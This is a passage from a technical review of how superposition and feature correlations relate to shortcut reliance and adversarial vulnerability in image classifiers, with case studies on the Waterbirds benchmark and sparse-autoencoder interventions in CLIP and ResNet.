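The reconstruction of shape is exact on 95% of images and off by 0.5 on the other 5%, so the mean squared error is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. A feature that is present half the time has a variance of 0.25, so the R² is 1 − 0.0125/0.25 = 0.95. Water has the same R², so the sum keeps 95% of the total variance, which is very good compression by the usual measures.

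But a landbird on water and a waterbird on land now have the same code. The rest of the network therefore has to give both images the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them.

If the same network, unchanged, is tested on images in which shape and water agree only half the time, the error of 0.5 occurs on half of the images, and the change in correlation alone lowers R² to 0.5. In this example, R² always equals the share of images in which the two features agree.

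The formula for constructive interference applies exactly here, giving a reconstructed shape of 0.5 × shape + 0.5 × water. The water term is interference, and in training it almost always supplies the half that the shape term lacks. It is also the shortcut, because it lets water count as evidence for a waterbird. In the bird network of the previous section, we could delete the water readout without removing the overlap. Here there is no separate water readout to delete, because water affects the reconstructed shape only through the overlap.

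With a second dimension, the network can avoid this problem by storing shape and water at right angles. All four kinds of image then get different codes, and R² is 1 for both features at any level of agreement.

Weight decay can prevent this even when the network has an empty dimension. Suppose the penalty is $\mu$ times the total squared length of the directions, added to the average reconstruction error. For a linear autoencoder, storing a component with variance $v$ lowers the total loss only if $\mu$ is below $2v$. The sum of shape and water (scaled to unit length) has a variance of 0.475, and the difference between them has a variance of only 0.025. So if $\mu$ is at least 0.05 but below 0.95, the network keeps the sum and ignores the difference. Only the difference distinguishes a landbird on water from a waterbird on land, but these images were too rare in training for the reduction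 in reconstruction error to outweigh the penalty.

### Is this superposition or merging?

Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition requires a decoder to recover each feature with an R² of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, but they leave $\varepsilon$ open. In one of their tests, they set the threshold at 0.5. Shape and water have an R² of 0.95, so they are in superposition by that standard, but they would count as merged at a threshold of 0.99.

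The answer also depends on which images we use to measure R². At 50% agreement, shape and water only just meet the threshold of 0.5, and at 40% they fail it. The same weights would then count as superposition on the training set and merging on the test set.

The shortcut causes errors on images where only one of the two features, shape or water, is present. On these images the stored sum is always 1, so it carries no information about which feature is present, and R² is 0. The average over all images is therefore misleading when explaining errors, because it suggests that the network stores both features well when it has merged them on the images where the errors occur. Someone who reports that two features are in superposition should say how accurately a decoder recovers them on images where only one is present.

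The definition also allows any decoder, including ones the network doesn't have. If the network stored the single number shape + 2 × water, the four kinds of image would have the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3. A suitable nonlinear decoder could recover both features perfectly from that code, but a linear decoder could not. It therefore helps to ask whether the network's later layers could separate the features, not just whether some decoder could.

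Prieto and colleagues' results include many intermediate cases. Words with an R² below 0.3 still lay in sensible clusters, such as medical words near other medical words. The network had placed them according to the words they appear with, without storing much about each one individually. An image classifier might do the same with a rare core feature, giving it a direction near that of its usual background but recovering it poorly. If so, a feature's sensible position among the network's directions is weak evidence that the network can recognise it against an unusual background.

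### What a classifier keeps

Unlike an autoencoder, a classifier only has to get the label right. If the label depends on shape, a network with one dimension could store shape, ignore water and make no errors. The pressure to merge the two features is therefore weaker or absent in a classifier, so the autoencoder results can't by themselves explain why a classifier would rely on water.

There is evidence that the make-up of the training data can also merge directions in classifiers. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer of a classifier, where each class has a direction and its score is the dot product of that direction with the layer's activity. To make the problem tractable, they let the activity for each training image take any value, subject to a limit on its average size. If all classes have the same number of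 images, the best class directions are spread out evenly. With ten classes, the dot product between any two directions, scaled to length one, is −1/9.

They then gave some classes many more images than others. Once the ratio of large to small classes passed a finite threshold, the directions of all the small classes became identical, which they named minority collapse. The network can't tell these classes apart because, on any given image, it gives them all the same score. They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by training a standard image network on seven classes of 5,000 images each and three smaller ones. The three small classes' directions became parallel at close to the predicted ratio.

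A shortage of dimensions is unlikely to be the reason, since the last layer of a popular image network usually has tens or hundreds of times as many dimensions as classes. A limit on the size of the weights makes a rarely needed distinction not worth storing, as in the shape-and-water example with weight decay. But Fang and colleagues' theorem is about rare classes and doesn't cover rare groups within a class, such as waterbirds on land.

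A more direct explanation for shortcut reliance is that classifiers learn the easier cue first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proved this for a simple task. Each input is a list of $d$ entries, each either 1 or −1. The correct label is 1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry alone is any help in predicting the label, so the network has to learn how they combine. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share $q$ of the training examples.

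They analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the weights, each based on a batch of examples. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially almost from the start. The weights on the XOR signal can also grow, but those on the shortcut have a large head start. The network soon gives correct, confident answers on nearly all the examples that fit the shortcut. These examples then produce only tiny corrections, and because they make up almost all of the training data, little is left to drive learning of the signal.

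If $q$ is small enough, the network almost always predicts the label that the shortcut indicates, even when that label is wrong. This holds even after roughly as much training as such a network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. The proof requires $q$ to shrink towards zero as inputs get longer, so strictly it covers only near-perfect correlations.

For weaker correlations, LaBonte and Muthukumar relied on simulations and a simplified calculation with one neuron. With inputs of length 100 and a shortcut that held in 90% of examples, the signal stayed suppressed in the run they show, but with a weaker correlation some neurons learned it after about 500 steps. In the one-neuron calculation, the signal grows at a rate of $2q(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$ once the shortcut has settled, where $q$ is the fraction of examples in which the shortcut fails. That rate is about 0.28 if the shortcut holds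 in 95% of examples and 0.09 if it holds in 99%, so the signal would take roughly three times as long to catch up in the second case.

In the runs where the network learned both the signal and the shortcut, its neurons split into two groups, one with large weights on the signal and the other with large weights on the shortcut. The network kept the shortcut even after it had learned the signal. So a strong correlation can make a classifier rely on a shortcut without making the shortcut share a direction with the core feature.

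A decoder should be able to distinguish these two effects of correlation in a real bird classifier. If the network merges shape and water, the decoder should fail to separate them on images that break their usual pairing. If the network has only learned water first, the decoder may recover shape well from a layer even though the output weights make little use of it. The test has to use the layer's activations rather than a sparse autoencoder's features, because the autoencoder may combine correlated features that the classifier keeps apart.

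## Adversarial images: predictive non-robust patterns and interference between features

Most attackers make an adversarial image by computing how much each pixel of an ordinary picture affects the network's scores, then changing every pixel very slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. Some researchers attribute the success of these attacks to faint patterns in photographs that predict the label and that networks learn to rely on. Others attribute it to superposition, which lets an attacker raise or lower one readout by activating features that overlap with it. Experiments support each explanation, and some fit both.

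### Faint patterns that predict the label

The best-known version of the data explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature more broadly than the sections above do, as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and features scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a feature is useful if

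$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

which means that $f$ tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, because an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

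An invented example shows how a feature can be useful and still break easily. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number varies independently between pictures with a standard deviation of 1, and a fixed pattern shifts every number by 0.02, one way for cats and the other way for dogs. Nobody could see a shift that small. But if a classifier adds up all 3,072 numbers, each multiplied by its sign in the cat pattern, the total averages about 61 for cats and −61 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 55. Classifying pictures by the sign of the total is right 87% of the time. An attacker can move the average cat total from 61 to −61 by shifting each number by 0.04 in the dog direction. This classifier uses only one feature, so superposition plays no part in its failure.

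To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the patterns were almost the only useful guide to the labels. For each picture in CIFAR-10, they chose a target class at random, altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. A picture might still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures and 10% for random guessing.

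The alterations might also have added a little visible content from the target class. Goh measured this leakage and found it could account for only a small amount of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a stricter version in which every picture of a class got the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled "cats". A network that learned what dogs look like from this set would call real dogs "cats" and do worse than guessing. The new network scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, networks scored 87.9% with the random labels and 64.4% with the fixed wrong labels.

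Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from training images. They used a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images with their correct labels. Starting from an unrelated picture, they adjusted the pixels until this robust network responded to it much as it did to the original photograph. Ordinary training on the resulting pictures produced a network with some resistance to attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports far less resistance from the same kind of data. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Either the filtering leaves many non-robust features in the pictures, or attacks of that strength also exploit something else.

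### Are non-robust features shortcuts?

Predictive non-robust patterns are in some ways shortcuts. People wouldn't use them to recognise a cat, and networks use them only because they predict the label. The resulting rule does well on the benchmark but fails under harder conditions, which is enough to meet Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut.

In the narrower sense, a shortcut is a feature that stops predicting the label when conditions change. For example, a water background no longer predicts a waterbird when a landbird stands in front of a lake. Non-robust features still predict the label on the ordinary test set, as the relabelling experiment showed, and mislead the network only when someone tampers with the image.

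This difference affects which fix works. Training photographs of waterbirds on land break the link between water and the label, which pushes the network to rely on other features. Adding more ordinary photographs won't break the link between a faint pattern and the label, because the pattern matches the label in nearly all of them. Adversarial training can, because it uses attacked images in which the pattern no longer matches the label.

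Some non-robust features may still be shortcuts in the narrower sense. CIFAR-10's training and test pictures come from the same collection, so a pattern introduced when people gathered or shrank the pictures would predict the label in both. Such a dataset artifact could fail on photographs from elsewhere, even without an attack. The relabelling experiment can't separate these artifacts from faint regularities in how cats and dogs look.

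### How an attacker uses overlap

The storage explanation needs no predictive pattern at all. Stevinson and colleagues worked it out for a small network whose inputs are amounts of evidence for each class, and whose correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the evidence into a few dimensions and computes a score for each class from them. Suppose that an attacker wants to change the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, and that there is a limit on the total squared change to the inputs. The best change to the evidence for class $i$ is then proportional to

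$$v_i \cdot (v_k - v_j),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction along which the network stores and reads evidence for class $i$. (Strictly, storing and reading use separate weights, but in the trained networks the two directions nearly coincided.)

If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the formula gives 1 for class $k$, −1 for class $j$ and 0 for every other class. The attacker can then only add real evidence for $k$ or remove real evidence for $j$. If the directions overlap, evidence for unrelated classes also helps the attacker.

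For five classes arranged in two dimensions as the pentagon described earlier, and an attack from class 1 to class 2, the formula gives −0.69 for class 1, 0.69 for class 2, 1.12 for class 3, 0 for class 4 and −1.12 for class 5. So a small change in the evidence for class 3 or class 5 has a larger effect than the same change in the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

Suppose an input contains 0.6 of evidence for class 1 and 0.5 for class 2. The network gives these classes scores of 0.75 and 0.69, so it correctly predicts class 1. Adding 0.07 of evidence for class 3 changes the scores to 0.70 and 0.71, and the network now predicts class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence and is still the correct answer. If the amounts of evidence are independent in training, evidence for class 3 was never a cue for class 2, so the error comes from the overlap alone, like the bird network's error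 on the bird-like post.

Real attacks on these small networks followed the formula closely. Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with the changes found by a standard attack that takes many small steps. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with ninety classes in thirty dimensions, compared with 0 for random changes.

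### Could overlap explain the relabelled photographs?

Ilyas and colleagues rule out one simple version of this idea. Under their definition, a feature can be non-robust because it combines a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. A readout with interference fits this definition because its own feature predicts the label, while the overlapping features add something an attacker can manipulate. But if the attacks had changed only the useless part, the new network would have learned nothing from the relabelled pictures that worked on clean photographs. The attacks must therefore have changed something that predicts the target class.

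An attack through overlapping features can also produce images that help a new network classify clean ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks learn from relabelled pictures because attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. They didn't test this, but the pentagon gives it some support. The attack's best change to the evidence for class $i$, averaged over all possible starting classes, is proportional to $v_i \cdot v_k$, which is largest when $i$ is the target class $k$. For a new network trained on these inputs, faint but real evidence for the target would therefore be the best guide to the label, and what the network learned would help on clean inputs.

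The relabelling experiment shows that attacks change predictive patterns, but it doesn't show how the attacked network stores those patterns. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the way a network stores a pattern could determine whether the pattern is robust. In their account, a feature that is fragile in one network could be robust in another that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision.

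### More superposition, or just different data?

Gorton and Lewis tested whether networks with more superposition are easier to attack. They trained 30 versions of the small autoencoder described earlier, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The probability that each feature was present ranged from 100% to 10% across the versions. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension. The attack changed each input by 10% of the average input's length, in a direction chosen to increase the reconstruction error.

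Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. With another attack, taken from Elhage and colleagues, the correlation was about 0.99.

But making features rarer also changes the data, which might make a network easier to attack for reasons unrelated to overlap. This experiment alone therefore can't distinguish a cause in the data from a cause in how the network stores features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the test inputs changed too. They expect this to work against their result, because when fewer features are present, more of the ReLUs output zero and block the attack.

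Their second experiment held the sparsity fixed and used adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs. The resulting networks stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack. In a pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. This is better evidence of a link between superposition and vulnerability, but adversarial training targets robustness directly and could reduce superposition as a side effect. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that robustness depends on how the features overlap as well as how many the network stores.

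For real image networks, they could run only the second kind of experiment. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activity of ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they used the autoencoder's error as a proxy, reasoning that a layer with more superposition is harder to reconstruct from a few active units. The autoencoders had lower errors on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another explanation, but adversarial training might instead confine the activity to fewer dimensions, which would make it easier to reconstruct even if none of the feature directions overlapped.

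They also counted the autoencoder's active units. In layer 4, the last of the network's four main stages, an average of 126 units were active on clean images and 351 under an attack that takes many small steps. We would expect this increase if the attack activates many overlapping features at once. However, a weaker, single-step attack raised the average only to 128. An autoencoder trained on clean images might also need extra units just because the attacked activity is unfamiliar. The paper gives layer 4 a width of 2,048, but a standard ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions there, so it isn't clear exactly what the counts describe.

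Sparse autoencoders seem to capture much of what an attack changes. When Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's activity in a larger vision transformer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the attacked images still fooled the network at least 89% of the time.

### Changing the width instead

Stevinson and colleagues avoided the problem with the data by changing the number of dimensions. When their small network had as many dimensions as classes, and therefore no overlap, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any strength they tried. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing which class had the most evidence.

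Attacks succeeded easily when the network had fewer dimensions than classes. At one attack strength, a network with two dimensions classified 98.7% of attacked inputs correctly with two classes, 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. Having more classes also makes the task harder, but that can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because a network with five dimensions still classified 87.2% correctly with ten classes.

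In this setting, overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim it is necessary, and the cat-and-dog classifier above is vulnerable without it.

They then inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores of vision transformers. An attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also affected seemingly unrelated classes, for example suppressing "horse" and boosting "ship". To see whether overlap explained this, they compared two measures for each class in every successful attack. The first, calculated from the network's weights alone, was the dot product of the class direction with the difference between the target and source directions. The second was how strongly the change in the pixels pushed the network towards that class.

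Excluding the source and target classes, the correlation between the two lists on CIFAR-10 fell steadily from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Two other types of image network showed the same trend.

The correlation of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, because with a two-dimensional layer both lists depend on directions in the same plane. Suppose the class directions are spread evenly around a circle, and an attack moves the layer's activity in a random direction that favours the target over the source. By a rough calculation, the correlation would then average 0.6 or 0.7. The observed value is higher than this baseline, so the attacks do seem to follow the overlaps.

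A bigger problem for the storage explanation is that widening the layer hardly protected the transformers. Going from two to ten dimensions greatly reduced the overlap, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. The share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after the attack therefore fell from about 20% to under 16%.

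Stevinson and colleagues read the flat accuracy under attack as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. It is also evidence that overlap between class directions in the last layer isn't the main reason these transformers are easy to fool. The overlap seems to affect which change to the image works best for an attacker. When the overlap shrinks, attacks can still succeed, perhaps through overlaps in earlier layers or through non-robust patterns.

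Similar effects appear without a narrow layer if training uses strong weight decay, which squeezes the layer's activity into a few dimensions. As Stevinson and colleagues increased the weight decay, the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. An ordinary training setting can therefore change the form attacks take, but we can't tell from the correlation whether it also makes them succeed more often.

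### Why one attack can fool many networks

An image altered to fool one network often fools other, separately trained networks. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the data, since networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar non-robust features. They trained five types of network on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images.

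Superposition predicts transfer as well, provided that the networks arrange their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starting points, using three kinds of data:

- When evidence for each class appeared independently, attacks made for one network fooled another 5% of the time.
- When the classes came in pairs whose evidence appeared together, the rate was 33%.
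- When the classes formed a ring, so that evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together, the rate was 98%.

The attack formula explains the pattern because it depends only on dot products between class directions. With independent data, many arrangements of these directions work equally well, so two networks are unlikely to learn the same one. With the ring, the networks' arrangements differ by little more than a rotation, which doesn't change the dot products.

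These results support the chain described earlier, in which correlations in the data affect how features are arranged and interfere, which in turn affects which attack works best. Attacks therefore transfer between networks trained on similarly correlated data. This transfer is poor evidence for choosing between the two explanations, since it results from the data under both.

The first link in the chain is less direct for photographs. Transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes similarly in each run. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on millions of other images, it reached nearly 100% accuracy and its classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied between runs. They suggest that the arrangement reflects which classes are hard for a network to distinguish, rather than correlations in the images themselves.

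Nakkiran, whom Ilyas and colleagues cite, constructed adversarial images that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network can't learn a good classifier from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. The 5% transfer rate for independent data suggests that interference could produce attacks that look like this.

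### Adversarial training can increase superposition

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested whether training against attacks reduces superposition and found that it often does not. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, we might expect such training to reduce it everywhere.

They fitted a sparse autoencoder to a layer and worked out each unit's share $p_i$ of the total activity. From these shares they computed a number of effective features,

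$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four units with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one unit has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition, which correlated with reference values at 0.94 in toy models.

Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in some settings and lowered it in others. On simple images of digits and clothing, it as much as doubled the number when there were two classes and cut it by up to 60% when there were ten. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 neurons lost effective features, while those with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the late layers rose up to fourfold. The gain in the late layers disappeared when Bereska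 and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width.

They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network with little spare capacity has to drop some features. Gorton and Lewis's results for ResNet-18 might fit this pattern, since telling 1,000 ImageNet classes apart is demanding. But the two groups used different data and proxies for superposition, so their results are only loosely comparable.

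The results are strong evidence against the claim that more superposition always means more vulnerability. They are weaker evidence against the claim that particular overlaps make a network vulnerable, because an effective feature count doesn't measure how the features interfere. A network could store more features and still arrange them so that they interfere little. The autoencoder might also split one feature into several. Bereska and colleagues call their measure a proxy and leave open whether superposition causes vulnerability. They also couldn't explain why mild adversarial training sometimes raised the count and stronger training then lowered it.

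### Do these results apply to ordinary errors?

An attacker can make many small feature changes add up in the same direction, which rarely happens in ordinary images. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a readout by 0.04, and each changes by 0.1. If an attacker chooses the signs so that every change pushes the readout the same way, the total interference is 100 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.4. With random signs, the typical total is √100 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.04, a tenth as much. A network can therefore be easy to attack through overlapping features even if the overlap causes few mistakes on ordinary images.

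Stevinson and colleagues saw a gap of this kind in the larger vision transformer. On images it had classified correctly, their attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, while random noise left it at 98%. They also tested the CIFAR-10 transformers with the narrow layer on images degraded by blur, noise, weather effects and other common problems. At every width, accuracy on these images was 85% to 87% of accuracy on clean ones. If overlap between class directions made networks fragile in general, this percentage should have risen as the layer widened and the overlap shrank.

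Clean accuracy rose with width, so overlap might cause some ordinary errors. But much of the transformers' improvement probably has another cause, because ResNet-50 did far better with about the same overlap. It classified 94.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with two dimensions and 97.2% with ten. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed at about 83% while the average overlap fell from 0.16 to 0.05. These results concern only class directions in the last layer. The experiments didn't vary the overlap between features such as water and sheen in earlier layers, which could cause more errors.

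Non-robust patterns may matter more for ordinary errors, because networks seem to use them on clean photographs as well as attacked ones. Blur or heavy compression could erase a faint pattern. The relabelling experiment didn't test this, since it used clean test photographs, but a small extension could. If the idea is right, blurring the test photographs should reduce accuracy more for networks trained on relabelled pictures than for those trained in the usual way.

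## Bird classifiers that rely on the background

Much of the research on background shortcuts in real networks uses Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labeled waterbirds, and all other species landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

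In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test images, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. The background therefore predicts the label in training but not in testing, which makes it a shortcut in the narrow sense. It is also a deliberate dataset artifact. The dataset is small by current standards, with 4,795 training images and 5,794 test images according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023).

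The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is a network's accuracy on its worst group. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), a network trained in the standard way averaged 97.3% accuracy but scored 63.2% on its worst group, waterbirds on land. It had classified the training images in every group perfectly, so it may have memorised the few that showed waterbirds on land.

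Average accuracy can hide the problem almost completely. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) weights each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set. A network that relied only on the background would have a weighted average of 95%, but it would classify only half of the evenly split test images correctly, and its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

### Retraining only the last layer

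A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may have merged bird shape with water, or it may still represent shape but give it too little weight in the final scores. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) checked this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by freezing every layer of a trained network except the last, then retraining the last layer on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the label. They reported state-of-the-art results on the usual shortcut benchmarks.

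Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to Waterbirds. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 72.86% to 92.55%, and accuracy on the two common groups fell only slightly.

The last layer can only take weighted sums of the activity it receives. If the earlier layers had merged waterbird shape with water, no choice of weights could have separated them. The features that distinguish the birds must therefore have already been present, and the original last layer had underweighted them. This is strong evidence that compression had not destroyed the core feature in that network.

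Fixing the error by retraining the last layer isn't evidence against superposition, because last-layer weights can often cancel an overlap, as they could have in the small bird network with only two features in each plane. Retraining on images that break the pairing of bird and background would favour such weights and remove the error. It would also remove the error if the two directions had been at right angles and the network had put too much weight on water.

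In later work, Le and colleagues also tried the method on photographs of skin lesions, where a coloured patch next to the lesion is a shortcut for "benign". Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell significantly. They questioned whether retraining had removed all the unwanted features.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably. On coloured handwritten digits, last-layer retraining did much worse after a comparable shift. Worst-group accuracy is an average over the species in the group, so a network can score well using cues that work only for the common ones.

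### Removing background units from CLIP

Last-layer retraining tests whether a network represents the bird, but not how it stores the background. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried to find CLIP's representation of the background and delete it. CLIP is trained to match images with their captions. It labels an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, so it can classify Waterbirds images without being trained on them. Any reliance on the background would then come from CLIP's training data, not from the 95% pairing.

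They trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of CLIP's image network, with 49,152 units (dictionary entries) for a layer of 768 dimensions. To find background units, they split the Waterbirds training images into water and land backgrounds. They then selected every unit whose average activity was higher on water images than on land images by more than a threshold, set those units to zero, and measured CLIP's accuracy.

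They used validation images to choose the threshold for each layer. Under a strict condition, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under a relaxed condition, they prioritized the worst group and let the other groups lose up to 4% in accuracy.

| What Joseph and colleagues removed | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.81% | 22.43% |
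| Background units in layer 2, strict condition | 68.99% | 24.61% |
| Background units in layer 5, relaxed condition | 70.07% | 36.6% |
| Random units in layer 5, relaxed condition | 68.62% | 22.43% |
| Neurons chosen in the same way, any layer, either condition | 68.81% | 22.43% |

The worst-group percentages all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 642, so the best strict result is an improvement of 14 images and the best relaxed result is an improvement of 91. Even with the relaxed result, CLIP got nearly two-thirds of the group wrong. The paper's summary table looks a little better because it pairs the 24.61% worst-group accuracy with an overall accuracy of 71.95%. In the full results, these figures come from two different autoencoders, and the one with 71.95% overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

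In the control, removing random units under the relaxed condition left worst-group accuracy between 22.12% and 22.59% in every layer, so the improvement depends on which units are removed.

The control with neurons is harder to interpret. Both accuracies stayed exactly at baseline in all twelve layers. Removing even a few neurons would usually change at least one of several thousand answers, so the search probably removed none. Perhaps every set of neurons that carried the background also carried something CLIP needed. But the thresholds, which ranged from 0.000001 to 1, may have suited the autoencoders' activity better than the neurons'.

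The selection method can also pick the wrong units. Bird type and background are correlated in the training images, so a unit can be more active on water without representing water. Suppose a unit responds only to waterbird shape, with strength 1, and both kinds of bird are equally common. Its average activity would be 0.95 on water backgrounds and 0.05 on land, nearly the same as for a unit that responds only to water. If each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, the shape unit's averages would both be 0.5. Joseph and colleagues did check which images activated the selected units most strongly, and those images showed the expected backgrounds. They could have avoided the ambiguity by selecting units on balanced images.

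### Silencing background units in AlexNet and ResNet-50

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) did use balanced images in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, an ESANN conference paper. They took two standard image networks pretrained on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and trained them further on Waterbirds. They then fitted a sparse autoencoder to the layer just before the final scores.

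They took the same number of labelled images from each of the four groups and calculated how strongly each unit's activity correlated with the presence of the background. They set the most strongly correlated 1% of units to zero, rebuilt the layer's activity from the rest, and passed it to the original last layer.

With 25 labelled images per group, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 83.3%, and its average accuracy over the groups rose from 82.7% to 90.8%. AlexNet's worst-group accuracy rose from 20.2% to 41.2%, or to 50.3% with 200 labelled images per group. Silencing more units raised ResNet-50's accuracy sharply at first, then barely changed it until over 70% of the units were silenced.

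The paper reports no results for silencing random units or ordinary neurons, though it claims that silencing neurons directly would reduce performance catastrophically. It also doesn't report accuracy when the last layer receives the autoencoder's reconstruction with every unit left on. A reconstruction always loses some of the original activity, and part of the gain could come from that loss.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They calculate the difference between the original activity and its reconstruction, change the unit they want to test, and add the difference back. Only the chosen unit's contribution changes, so any effect on the output must come from that change.

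Ahsan and colleagues' comparisons also show that retraining the last layer doesn't work equally well for every network. With 200 labelled images per group, it brought ResNet-50 to 83.4%, about the same as silencing units, but AlexNet only to 57.0%, no better than with 25 images. Training on equal numbers of images from each group brought AlexNet to 72.1%. If that training also changed the earlier layers, as this method usually does, AlexNet's original layers may have lost some of the bird's shape or stored it in a form that the last layer couldn't use. The core feature was often present but given too little weight, though this may not be true of every network.

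### Does better isolation mean superposition?

Joseph and colleagues' results suggest that a sparse dictionary isolates the background better than single neurons do. Superposition would explain this, but so would a rotation like the one in the cat and car example, where the features don't overlap. If CLIP spread its water feature over all 768 neurons, deleting neurons would damage other features long before it removed water, whereas deleting a dictionary entry along the water direction would remove water without damaging them.

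The dictionary's size doesn't settle the question either, because the researchers chose it and an autoencoder can split one feature into many units.

We can learn even less about superposition from Ahsan and colleagues' results, since they made no comparison with neurons. Their improvement shows that the autoencoder's units can separate some of the background from some of the bird, but not whether the two overlapped in the network.

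Researchers have isolated shortcuts without any sparse dictionary. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used principal component analysis, which describes a layer's activity along directions that are all at right angles. They applied it separately to the training images of each ImageNet class, after multiplying each neuron's activity by its weight in that class's score. This splits the score of class $k$ for an image $x$ into one contribution per component, plus a constant:

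$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}.$$

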